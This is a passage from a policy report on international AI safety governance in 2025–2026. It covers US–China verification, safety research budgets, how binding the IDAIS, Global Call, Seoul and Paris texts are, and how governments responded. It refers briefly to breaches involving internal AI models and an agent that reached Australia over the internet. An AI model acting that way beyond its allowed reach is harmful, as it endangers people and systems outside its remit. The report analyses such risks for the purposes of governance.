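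Inspectors could never prove beyond doubt that no hidden training run existed, but they could make one expensive, slow and likely to leak. Governments would have to decide whether that was enough. It might be for a rule against very large runs, but not for a rule against something a small model could do.

### Checks between rivals

Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the United States and China should not wait for trust before building these methods, since Cold War arms control didn't wait for it either. Dong also thinks China might reject an inspection even if the technology worked perfectly. American institutions wrote many of the standards for judging frontier models, and in Dong's view terms such as "safety case" have become tools for protecting American companies. Joint research would help because both countries could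 check the methods for hidden advantages before either had to rely on them.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, is still working on verification. In November 2026 it published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. The paper describes verification as a way for them to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

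Checking some promises would require quite different methods. The same month, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Counting chips would not show whether an officer had really considered a strike or just approved the system's recommendation.

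### One third of the budget

Most of these methods need funding before they can work. Baker and colleagues concluded that the technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories had asked for at least one third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. One third of that is about $2.2 billion. If spending continued at the same rate, the company would owe about $4.5 billion over a full year.

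Actual safety spending is much harder to measure, because accounting rules don't require companies to separate it from other research. People in the field roughly estimate that outside funding for AI safety research, mostly from philanthropists, was a little over $100 million in 2024. The Beijing request, one third of OpenAI's budget, would be about 40 times as much. This comparison overstates the shortfall, since the estimate excludes developers' own safety teams. Some newer commitments are also larger. Anthropic and Accenture's joint evaluation plan comes to about $400 million a year, still less than a tenth of what OpenAI alone would spend under the Beijing request.

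A voluntary target is unlikely to work, because a company that moved a third of its budget to safety while its competitors did not would fall behind. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Baker and colleagues also note that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

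The Beijing signatories didn't explain why they chose one third, and a lower figure might be easier to agree on. Concordia AI reports that a speaker at one of its forums suggested 10% of AI research and development spending, which for OpenAI would be about $1.3 billion a year.

### What would count as safety research?

The definition of safety work matters more than the percentage. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separates two kinds of safety work. The first has little effect on how capable a model is, and includes tools for detecting harmful content, incident response plans, and ways to shut a system down. The second is hard to separate from ordinary development. For example, making a model more reliable makes it both safer and easier to sell.

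A company with a research budget of $10 billion might spend $0.5 billion on monitoring, testing and shutdown systems, and another $3 billion on making its models follow instructions more reliably. Its safety spending would be 5% of the budget under a narrow definition that counts only the first amount, but 35% under a broad one that counts both. The broad definition would let it meet the Beijing target without changing anything. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", where companies describe advances in capability as safety work.

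Counting routine operations as safety research could create a similar loophole. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing for its most capable training runs, or a sixth of the resulting total. If monitoring counted, the company would be halfway to devoting a third of the computing on those runs to safety research, even though monitoring a model is different from finding out how to make it safe. A usable rule would need a list of eligible work and an outside auditor to check the accounts.

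### The global funds

The IDAIS Venice statement proposes funds that would pay for independent research. These would address a weakness in the Beijing request, which could leave developers in control of most of the money. A company has little reason to study how to detect its own violations, or to publish a result that would delay its next product.

The signatories wanted the funds to reach a "significant fraction" of world spending but gave no percentage. Even a small one could add substantially to the money for safety research. At the 2025 rate, 1% of OpenAI's research budget would be $134 million a year, more than the low estimate of all outside funding for safety research in 2024. The statement does not say how much each state would contribute or who would choose the projects.

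The statement is also unclear about whether companies should pay. Its summary lists governments and philanthropists as funders, to keep the research independent, but the detailed section adds corporations. Developers have most of the money and create much of the risk, so it seems fair for them to contribute. A compulsory levy that gave companies no say in how the funds spend it would protect researchers better than donations, which a company could stop after an unwelcome finding.

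The money could also fund research on "safe-by-design" systems, which are safe from the outset, as the IDAIS scientists requested in Shanghai. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Venice statement, has argued for this approach because existing safety methods are fragile under attack. Song wants secure systems with provable guarantees.

One early project is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-V1, which Concordia AI describes as exploring mathematical checks on code written by AI agents. If the checks worked, inspectors could check a proof instead of watching everything a program did. The proof would cover the code but not the model that wrote it. The summaries of the Shanghai statement include no budget or deadline for the research.

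### Is AI safety a global public good?

The Venice signatories argued for shared funding on the grounds that AI safety is a global public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Clean air is a standard example. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe would also benefit every country, including those that paid nothing towards it.

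This is why public goods tend to be underfunded. Suppose a new safety method costs $100 million and would save each of ten countries $30 million in expected damage. Together they would gain $300 million, so the research is worth doing. But a country that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $10 million and come out $20 million ahead. A company faces the same problem, because it bears the full cost of its safety work and gets only part of the benefit.

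If one country expected to save $150 million, however, it would gain by paying the whole cost itself. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes act this way on AI safety, although acting separately could also make them race one another.

Several of the paper's co-authors, including Robert Trager, have signed statements at the dialogues but still find serious problems with the label. It fits the result, a world with less risk from AI, and much of the knowledge that safety research produces. It doesn't fit the resources the research needs, because two laboratories can't use the same expert or chip at the same time. Companies can also keep safety tools secret, and governments may not want to share a tool that would improve a rival's models.

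The label could also weaken responsibility. If safety is everyone's job, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may do less than they should. Companies might cut their own research if they expected to have to give away the results. Poorer countries also worry that common safety rules could slow their development while richer countries keep the benefits of AI. In climate negotiations, governments responded to a similar complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but not the same ones.

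Different kinds of safety work need different numbers of contributors. A breakthrough in mathematical proofs could help everyone even if a single laboratory made it, so a few rich states could fund the search. Monitoring has to work wherever developers build dangerous systems, because one badly supervised laboratory could put everyone at risk. The funds that the Venice statement calls for would be better suited to the breakthrough than to monitoring, which needs inspectors and equipment in many countries for years.

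Verification methods are probably the best candidates for shared funding because a country gains little by keeping them secret. Its rivals won't believe its proof of compliance unless they can examine how the method works. Keeping a more capable model secret, by contrast, can benefit a country.

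## How specific and binding are these demands?

The exact wording of the IDAIS statements and the Global Call matters as much as the technology for enforcing them, because inspectors can check a rule only if it is clear what counts as a breach. For example, a tamper-proof meter on a chip is little use if nobody has set a limit on computing.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate international rules on three scales:

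- **Obligation:** how far a rule legally binds states or other actors
- **Precision:** how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids
- **Delegation:** how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes

A rule can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 test-ban treaty is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone outside the governments that signed it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three scales.

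Wording can weaken even a binding treaty. The International Monetary Fund's founding articles, for example, require members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. But a vague rule can be strong if someone has the authority to decide what it means. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to decide what that covers. Most international rules have no such court, so the governments or companies they are meant to restrain usually interpret the rules themselves.

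The three scales measure the form of a rule, not its effects. Abbott and colleagues point out that a more precise rule isn't always stricter. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly", but a limit of 55 gives them no reason to.

The IDAIS statements and the Global Call are not legally binding, because private individuals wrote them. It is more useful to ask what kind of rule a government would get if it enacted their sentences unchanged. To help answer that, a reader can check whether each sentence names who must act, a threshold, a deadline, a form of evidence, and a consequence for failing to comply.

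### Eight measures against five checks

A tick in the table means an official could apply the wording without first making a major decision. A dash means the text does not cover the point.

| Measure | Who must act | Threshold | Deadline | Evidence | Consequence | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration (Beijing) | "We" | "certain compute or capability thresholds" | "immediately" | – | "levers", unspecified | 0 |
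| Market access (Beijing) | – | "global standards", not yet written | – | "an international audit" ✓ | Loss of "access to global markets" ✓ | 2 |
| Safety research spending (Beijing) | "AI developers and government funders" ✓ | "at least one third" ✓ | – | – | – | 2 |
| Incident reporting (Venice) | "Experts and safety authorities" set it up; nobody named to report | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Safety case (Venice) | "Developers" ✓ | "specified thresholds", without figures | "prior to deploying" ✓ | "a quantitative analysis" ✓ | Expert approval, which states "could require" | 3 |
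| Independent audits (Venice) | "States" ✓ | – | "pre-deployment" ✓ | Access to "staff, systems and records" ✓ | – | 3 |
| Agreement on red lines (Global Call) | "governments" ✓ | "clear and verifiable", undefined | "by the end of 2026" ✓ | – | "robust enforcement mechanisms", unspecified | 2 |
| Licences and audits (Global Call FAQ) | "National Governments" ✓ | "advanced AI systems", undefined | – | "mandatory safety audits" ✓ | "severe penalties", unspecified | 2 |

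The measures pass 14 of the 40 checks. Some scores are debatable. "Immediately" could have counted as a deadline, and "a quantitative analysis" could have failed because nobody knows how convincing it must be. Changing either score would not alter the pattern much.

Five of the eight measures name who must act, but only one has a usable threshold, and a different one has the only definite consequence. A company therefore couldn't tell from these texts both when any given rule would start to apply to it and what would happen if it broke that rule.

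The few numbers and dates also don't apply to the measures that could stop a dangerous model. The only figure, one third, is for research budgets, and the only calendar date is for concluding an agreement whose contents are still open. Registration, safety cases and licences would let a government find a risky model or keep it off the market, but none of them has a figure. The one definite consequence, losing access to markets, falls on countries and not directly on the developer that broke a rule.

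The Global Call for AI Red Lines organisers have been more exact about what to forbid. Their example on cyberattacks covers "at minimum" three things: mass password-stealing scams that a novice could run with AI, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. An expert could start designing tests from that list. The FAQ does not explain in similar detail what a licence would require or how large a penalty should be.

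The Tsinghua IIIS notice on the London statement also gives no deadline for strengthening the safeguards, even though the signatories expected the danger to arrive within a year.

### Did Venice gain detail and lose force?

The Venice statement uses weaker wording on market access and research spending, but its signatories only partly traded strong wording for extra detail.

Nearly every request in the Beijing roadmap uses "should". The verbs in the IDAIS text from Venice vary much more:

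| Wording | What the Venice signatories attached it to |
|---|---|
| "must" | Developers demonstrating to national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines; states funding AI Safety Institutes |
| "should" | Developers submitting safety cases; states mandating tests and audits; experts and authorities setting up incident reporting |
| "can" or "could" | States requiring expert approval of safety cases; an international body setting standards; penalties between states |
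| "should consider" | The international community setting up all three of the statement's main processes |

The duty on developers became stronger between the Beijing and Venice statements. The Beijing statement says the "onus should be on developers" to show that their systems are safe, while the Venice statement says they "must demonstrate" it. But the power to act against a developer that fails to do so became weaker. A safety case only informs a regulator that can't reject it, so this was the most damaging part to weaken.

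The phrase "should consider" weakens every demand listed under it. The safety assurance framework contains a "must", but the framework is itself one of three processes that the international community "should consider setting up". A government that considered the framework and rejected it would have met this demand. The same is true of emergency preparedness, including registration and incident reporting.

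The statement's choice of verbs matters because a government lawyer drafting a law from it would have little else to go on, and a company lobbying against mandatory approval could fairly point out that the scientists had made approval optional. But some of the variation may be accidental, since a large group agreed the text at a four-day meeting.

### Beijing's sentence on registration

The most urgent request in either statement is in the IDAIS text from Beijing. It begins "We should immediately implement domestic registration", but almost all the details are left for others to decide.

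"We" has to mean governments here. "Implement" suggests that a design already exists, but the text contains none. Governments also can't register models "immediately," because they must first choose the threshold for registration, which the sentence doesn't specify.

"Domestic" registration leaves each country to act alone. If one government set its threshold at 10²³ FLOP and another at 10²⁷, a developer that used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to register only in the first country, and both governments could say they had done what the scientists asked. The signatories also wanted regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements" to prevent systems from crossing red lines, but it is unclear whether these include a common registration threshold.

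The registration sentence is imprecise mainly because it refers to "certain" thresholds without specifying them. The word "or" also lets a government use compute, capability or both. The lowest level on Abbott and colleagues' precision scale is a rule so loose that nobody can determine whether conduct complies with it, and the registration sentence is close to that level. An observer could conclude that a country with no register had failed to comply, but could not conclude the same about a country that set its threshold too high for any model to reach.

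The scientists could have used one of the two compute thresholds that President Biden's executive order had set the previous October. A group with prominent Chinese members may have been reluctant to endorse an American number, or the signatories may have expected any number to go out of date. Both are good reasons for caution, but a provisional figure with a review date would have dealt with the risk of going out of date.

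### The Global Call's sentence on 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines names both an actor and a deadline. Its core text ends by urging governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and says these lines should be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

"Urge" is a mild verb, as it has to be when private citizens address governments. In the previous paragraph, the signatories wrote that governments "must act decisively", which is stronger wording but a vaguer request, because it doesn't specify any action.

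"Governments" could mean all governments, only those with frontier developers, or any group willing to sign. "Agreement" could mean a treaty or a political declaration like the Helsinki Final Act. "Operational" might mean that regulators are already applying the red lines, or only that experts have defined them well enough to test. "Robust" has no agreed meaning in this setting.

The sentence can be read loosely or strictly. If 20 countries without a major AI developer signed a declaration in December 2026 that banned AI control of nuclear weapons and promised national penalties, a generous reader could say they had met the request. A strict reader would want a binding treaty that included the United States and China, with inspectors already working. The FAQ adds an even easier reading, under which governments would only need to have started negotiations.

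The deadline is still valuable because it gives the public a specific day to ask whether governments have reached an agreement, which no other measure in the table does. A journalist can ask a foreign minister on 1 January 2027 what has been signed. Without the deadline, governments could say indefinitely that they were working towards an agreement.

### The promises companies made in Seoul

Another voluntary text shows what difference names and dates can make. In May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice dialogues, 16 companies agreed to the pledges in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

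Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The Seoul text passes three of the five checks. It names the actors, the deadline and the required evidence, which is a published framework. It has no common threshold, because each company sets its own, and no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The Venice safety case also passes three checks, but an important difference is that the companies that signed in Seoul had the power to do what they promised, and anyone could check online whether they had published their frameworks.

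Twelve of the 20 companies published the frameworks they had promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these frameworks, along with six companies that had published nothing. The other two had published something narrower. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to keep the promise, including the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

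The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest assessment, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of them had signed the Seoul commitments. Two of those seven, Z.ai and Mistral, still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic and Meta each reported having put most of its framework into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs.

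Z.ai also signed the Global Call, whose core text asks governments to "enforce" companies' voluntary commitments, including one that Z.ai itself had failed to meet.

The contents of the frameworks are weaker than the publication record. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the Midas Project graded the companies' policies soon after the deadline and found their risk thresholds vague and incomplete. The best grade was Anthropic's B-. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have scored much higher by adopting existing practices. The evaluators also found the wording so vague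 that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

Some of the firmest promises became weaker in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, in some cases because of what competitors might do. It traces Anthropic's change to version 3.0 of the company's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. These changes weaken the one promise that would have stopped a dangerous model, though they may not break the letter of the Seoul text, which allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

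The institute's judgments warrant some caution. It has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral objected that the institute's method penalises developers who publish their models' weights. Four of the seven graders, including Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, signed the Global Call, so they are not neutral about whether voluntary promises are enough. But whether a company has published a framework is a factual question, and METR's separate list matches the institute's findings on Z.ai and Mistral.

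Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the promise made there did not cause all 12 frameworks. Legal deadlines may matter more than the promise, since the institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching requirements in the EU and the United States.

Even so, the record supports the limited conclusion that most companies complied where the Seoul text was specific, and that outsiders could name those that didn't. When the text left companies to define "intolerable" and judge themselves, they wrote loose thresholds and later weakened some of their promises. Abbott and colleagues would expect this from an imprecise rule that no outsider has the authority to interpret.

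### Does vagueness only buy signatures?

Critics can argue that so many people signed the IDAIS statements and the Global Call because the wording is vague. A former president, a labour economist and an AI company can all support "robust enforcement mechanisms" but might disagree over whether a regulator should be able to revoke the company's licence. On this view, a long list of names is evidence that people want rules, but not that they agree on any, and diplomats will have to make the hard choices later with less time.

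This is partly true. The Global Call's organisers have acknowledged leaving the risk of human extinction out of their main message to keep the coalition broad. Abbott and colleagues note that imprecision in treaties is usually a deliberate political choice rather than a drafting failure.

Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that softer arrangements have real advantages and that governments, companies and activists often prefer them. General commitments can also become more precise over time, and the protection of the ozone layer is an encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise rules on the substances that damage the ozone layer, and they later developed a procedure for dealing with countries that did not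 comply. But the whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalization over time, and the exchange-rate regime became looser.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines makes a similar argument in its FAQ. It says the definition of each red line must come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", so the Call's job is to start them. The organisers want specialists to do the detailed work, and give the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has begun listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

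For the definitions of the red lines, this is a good reply. Campaigners have no authority to decide when a weapon is under meaningful human control, and governments would be unlikely to accept a definition they had no part in writing. The talks have also produced something. The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the same six areas of concern came up each time:

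- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

These results are less independent than described, because the same campaign organised all the workshops. A list of topics is also much less specific than a definition an inspector could use.

The reply is a weaker defense of the deadline. If the Call only opens talks, it should have asked for talks to begin by the end of 2026, as the FAQ does. The core text instead asks for an agreement by then, about 15 months after the launch. Governments took longer than that to get from the general ozone treaty to the precise one, even though the first treaty gave them a starting point.

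The reply is even weaker for the Beijing statement, because that statement came out of a scientific dialogue. According to Dong, scientists can determine which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, but where to place red lines remains partly political. By that standard, the Beijing signatories were right to leave the details of market penalties to governments. But they could have said more about evidence, since they listed tests, guarantees and proofs without choosing among them. They could also at least have proposed a registration threshold for governments to accept or change.

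The gaps in the Venice statement are the easiest to justify, because it names bodies to fill them. National authorities would agree on the emergency measures, an international body could set standards, and experts would regularly update the list of verified practices. This arrangement is closer to the Sherman Act than to the Seoul commitments, because someone other than the companies would interpret the vague words. It only works once those bodies exist and have the power to decide, and the statement has no fallback for the years before then.

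The signatories could also have filled some of the gaps without a negotiating mandate. They could have defined "tripwire", given an example of an incident that developers should report, and suggested a 15-day reporting deadline until governments agreed on another. A provisional rule like that might have lost them a few signatures, but it would have given officials a text to amend.

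## Have governments taken up these demands?

Governments wrote several texts of their own on frontier AI in 2026. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers of the Global Call had hoped to use such attention, and their FAQ suggests a series of meetings through which governments could have moved towards an agreement by the end of 2026.

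### The route to an agreement

The AI Impact Summit in India came first, in February 2026. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ, the organisers suggested that states could use the summit to endorse some initial red lines, based on the promises companies had made in Seoul. Their later account of the campaign's progress mentions a workshop they held in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by governments. An endorsement would have been the campaign's biggest success, and the organisers would have reported it, so governments almost certainly didn't endorse any red lines at the summit.

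The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The organisers hoped that it would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and end with a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. This was ambitious, because the General Assembly had created the dialogue for discussion, not negotiation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Governments' autumn declarations contain no red lines from Geneva.

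The organisers had also hoped for a brief on red lines from the UN's scientific panel on AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. The panel released a brief on 22 November, but it was about capacity-building, including the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages.

By 5 December there was no sign of a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, the organisers' two options for the end of the year.

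On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia introduced the draft, which would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. Nothing in EconoTimes' account suggests that the draft contains red lines.

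The vote still shows how difficult a resolution on red lines might be, because governments that agree about the risks can disagree about where to negotiate. Norway and Japan voted against the draft, and the EU and Canada objected to it, although all of them supported new safety measures for frontier AI that autumn. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before participants in that process had discussed the substance.

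The long-running talks on autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's ten examples, are not encouraging either. A General Assembly committee voted 163–5 on the subject in November, but a Geneva conference that month ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026). The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most others want.

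Governments can no longer meet the Global Call's deadline on a strict reading, since they would have only 26 days to agree on red lines, put them into operation and create robust means of enforcement. They could in theory still meet the easier version in the FAQ, because a group of ministers could announce negotiations at any time.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This target is later than the Global Call's deadline, and it is for a risk-management framework rather than an agreement on red lines. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to press governments to meet the target.

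### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It lists leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, as well as the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries supported the call.

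The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

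This is close to the Venice programme. The threshold works a little like a tripwire, with a condition and a response agreed in advance, although the response is only a meeting. The leaders didn't say which capabilities would count or what states should decide at the meeting.

The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it looks, because it describes testing that companies should put into their own protocols, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring it. A company could make testing mandatory for its staff and later change the policy, as several companies did with their promises to pause. By the five checks used for the earlier texts, the request for testing specifies who must act, when, and what evidence they need, but it sets no threshold for which models it covers and no penalty.

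The text contains no prohibition. Its nearest equivalent is the principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, which doesn't specify anything developers may not build. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, responded to the Call with a demand closer to a red line. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he wanted companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The Beijing signatories also wanted to restrict this.

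### The Paris declaration

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The governments include France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

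Developers signed it, so some of the promises are their own. They committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms could have mattered in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which involved internal models, and they cover a stage that the Venice statement's automatic shutdown does not.

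The shutdown promise partly overlaps with the Global Call's red line on systems that nobody can shut down. In Paris, developers promised to build an off switch but did not promise to stop if they couldn't make one work. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of a model whose weights are public or stolen.

Other parts of the declaration are much weaker. It says developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of agreeing on categories and sharing timely information, and agreed that it would be worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could claim to have kept to that wording without doing anything new about incidents.

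Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could be useful because researchers expect whistleblowers to be critical if countries need to verify an agreement soon.

### Bridgetown and the Secretary-General's appeal

Guterres made the November appeal in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN co-hosted. The proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to apply these measures. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Reporting near misses would go much further than California's SB 53, which mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm.

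The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Shared benefits, which the Venice statement had left out, were therefore one of the main subjects in Bridgetown.

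Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, supported a "kill switch" that would let a government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. This would give a small country some protection without a treaty or its own regulator, provided that the company agreed and the country could manage without the model. It would not have stopped an agent like the one in the Medicare breach, which reached Australia over the internet although nobody there had bought it.

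Macron told the same summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets. This resembles the market-access conditions in the Beijing and Venice statements, but the declaration he was promoting contains no such condition.

The table compares the texts. For Bridgetown, a dash means only that neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reported the measure.

| Measure | Call for Control, September | Paris declaration, November | Bridgetown and Guterres, November |
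|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, under company protocols | A common evaluation framework, with national authorities setting or recognising standards | Common approaches to testing |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, with sufficient access | Yes, but developers support it "where appropriate" | Yes |
| Incident sharing | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories recognise its value | Serious incidents and near misses |
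| International body | States to explore creating one | Signatories to explore a "cooperation mechanism" | Independent oversight, with no institution named |
| Response to a capability threshold | A meeting of states | – | – |
| Shutdown mechanisms | – | Developers commit to build them | Mottley supports a national "kill switch" |
| Wider access to AI or to testing | Access to expertise and evaluation in all regions | More accessible evaluation methods and results | Investment in computing power and skills |
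| Model registration | – | – | – |
| Safety cases | – | – | – |
| Fixed share of budgets for safety research | – | – | – |
| Prohibitions | None | None | None in the framework; Guterres separately supports a ban on autonomous weapons |

Independent evaluation and incident sharing appear in all three columns. An international body appears only as an idea to explore or as oversight by an unnamed institution. Governments therefore took up the broad ideas that many organisations share but left out more distinctive requests from the dialogues, such as registering models and spending a third of research budgets on safety.

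### The United States

The United States is not on the published signatory list of either the September Call or the Paris declaration. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the United States would encourage the technology and "not rein it in", but would watch it closely.

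A week later, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

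The Accord is more specific about audits than the Venice statement or the September Call because it names the companies and sets a date. It also includes Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. But auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have no common measure to apply. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the audits' independence will depend on the contracts, for example on whether a company can dismiss an auditor after a bad report.

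Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early the government could act and what it could demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
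- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would require something close to the expert approval that the Venice statement left optional. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the kind of inside access that METR now has at Anthropic by invitation. It would also go further than any of the autumn texts by letting officials slow development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law in January 2027, it would not have its full effect until the middle of 2028.

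Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and then win either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump's position has moved a little. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). The Global Call asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms", so for now Trump's position is almost directly opposed to it.

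### China

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly about international rules. President Xi Jinping has called for early-warning and emergency response systems, which would fit well with the Venice statement. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus and proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ lists Li among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails". This overstates what Li said at the conference, since countries can reach a broad consensus without making it binding. The list also includes the US vice president, JD Vance, which is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's position.

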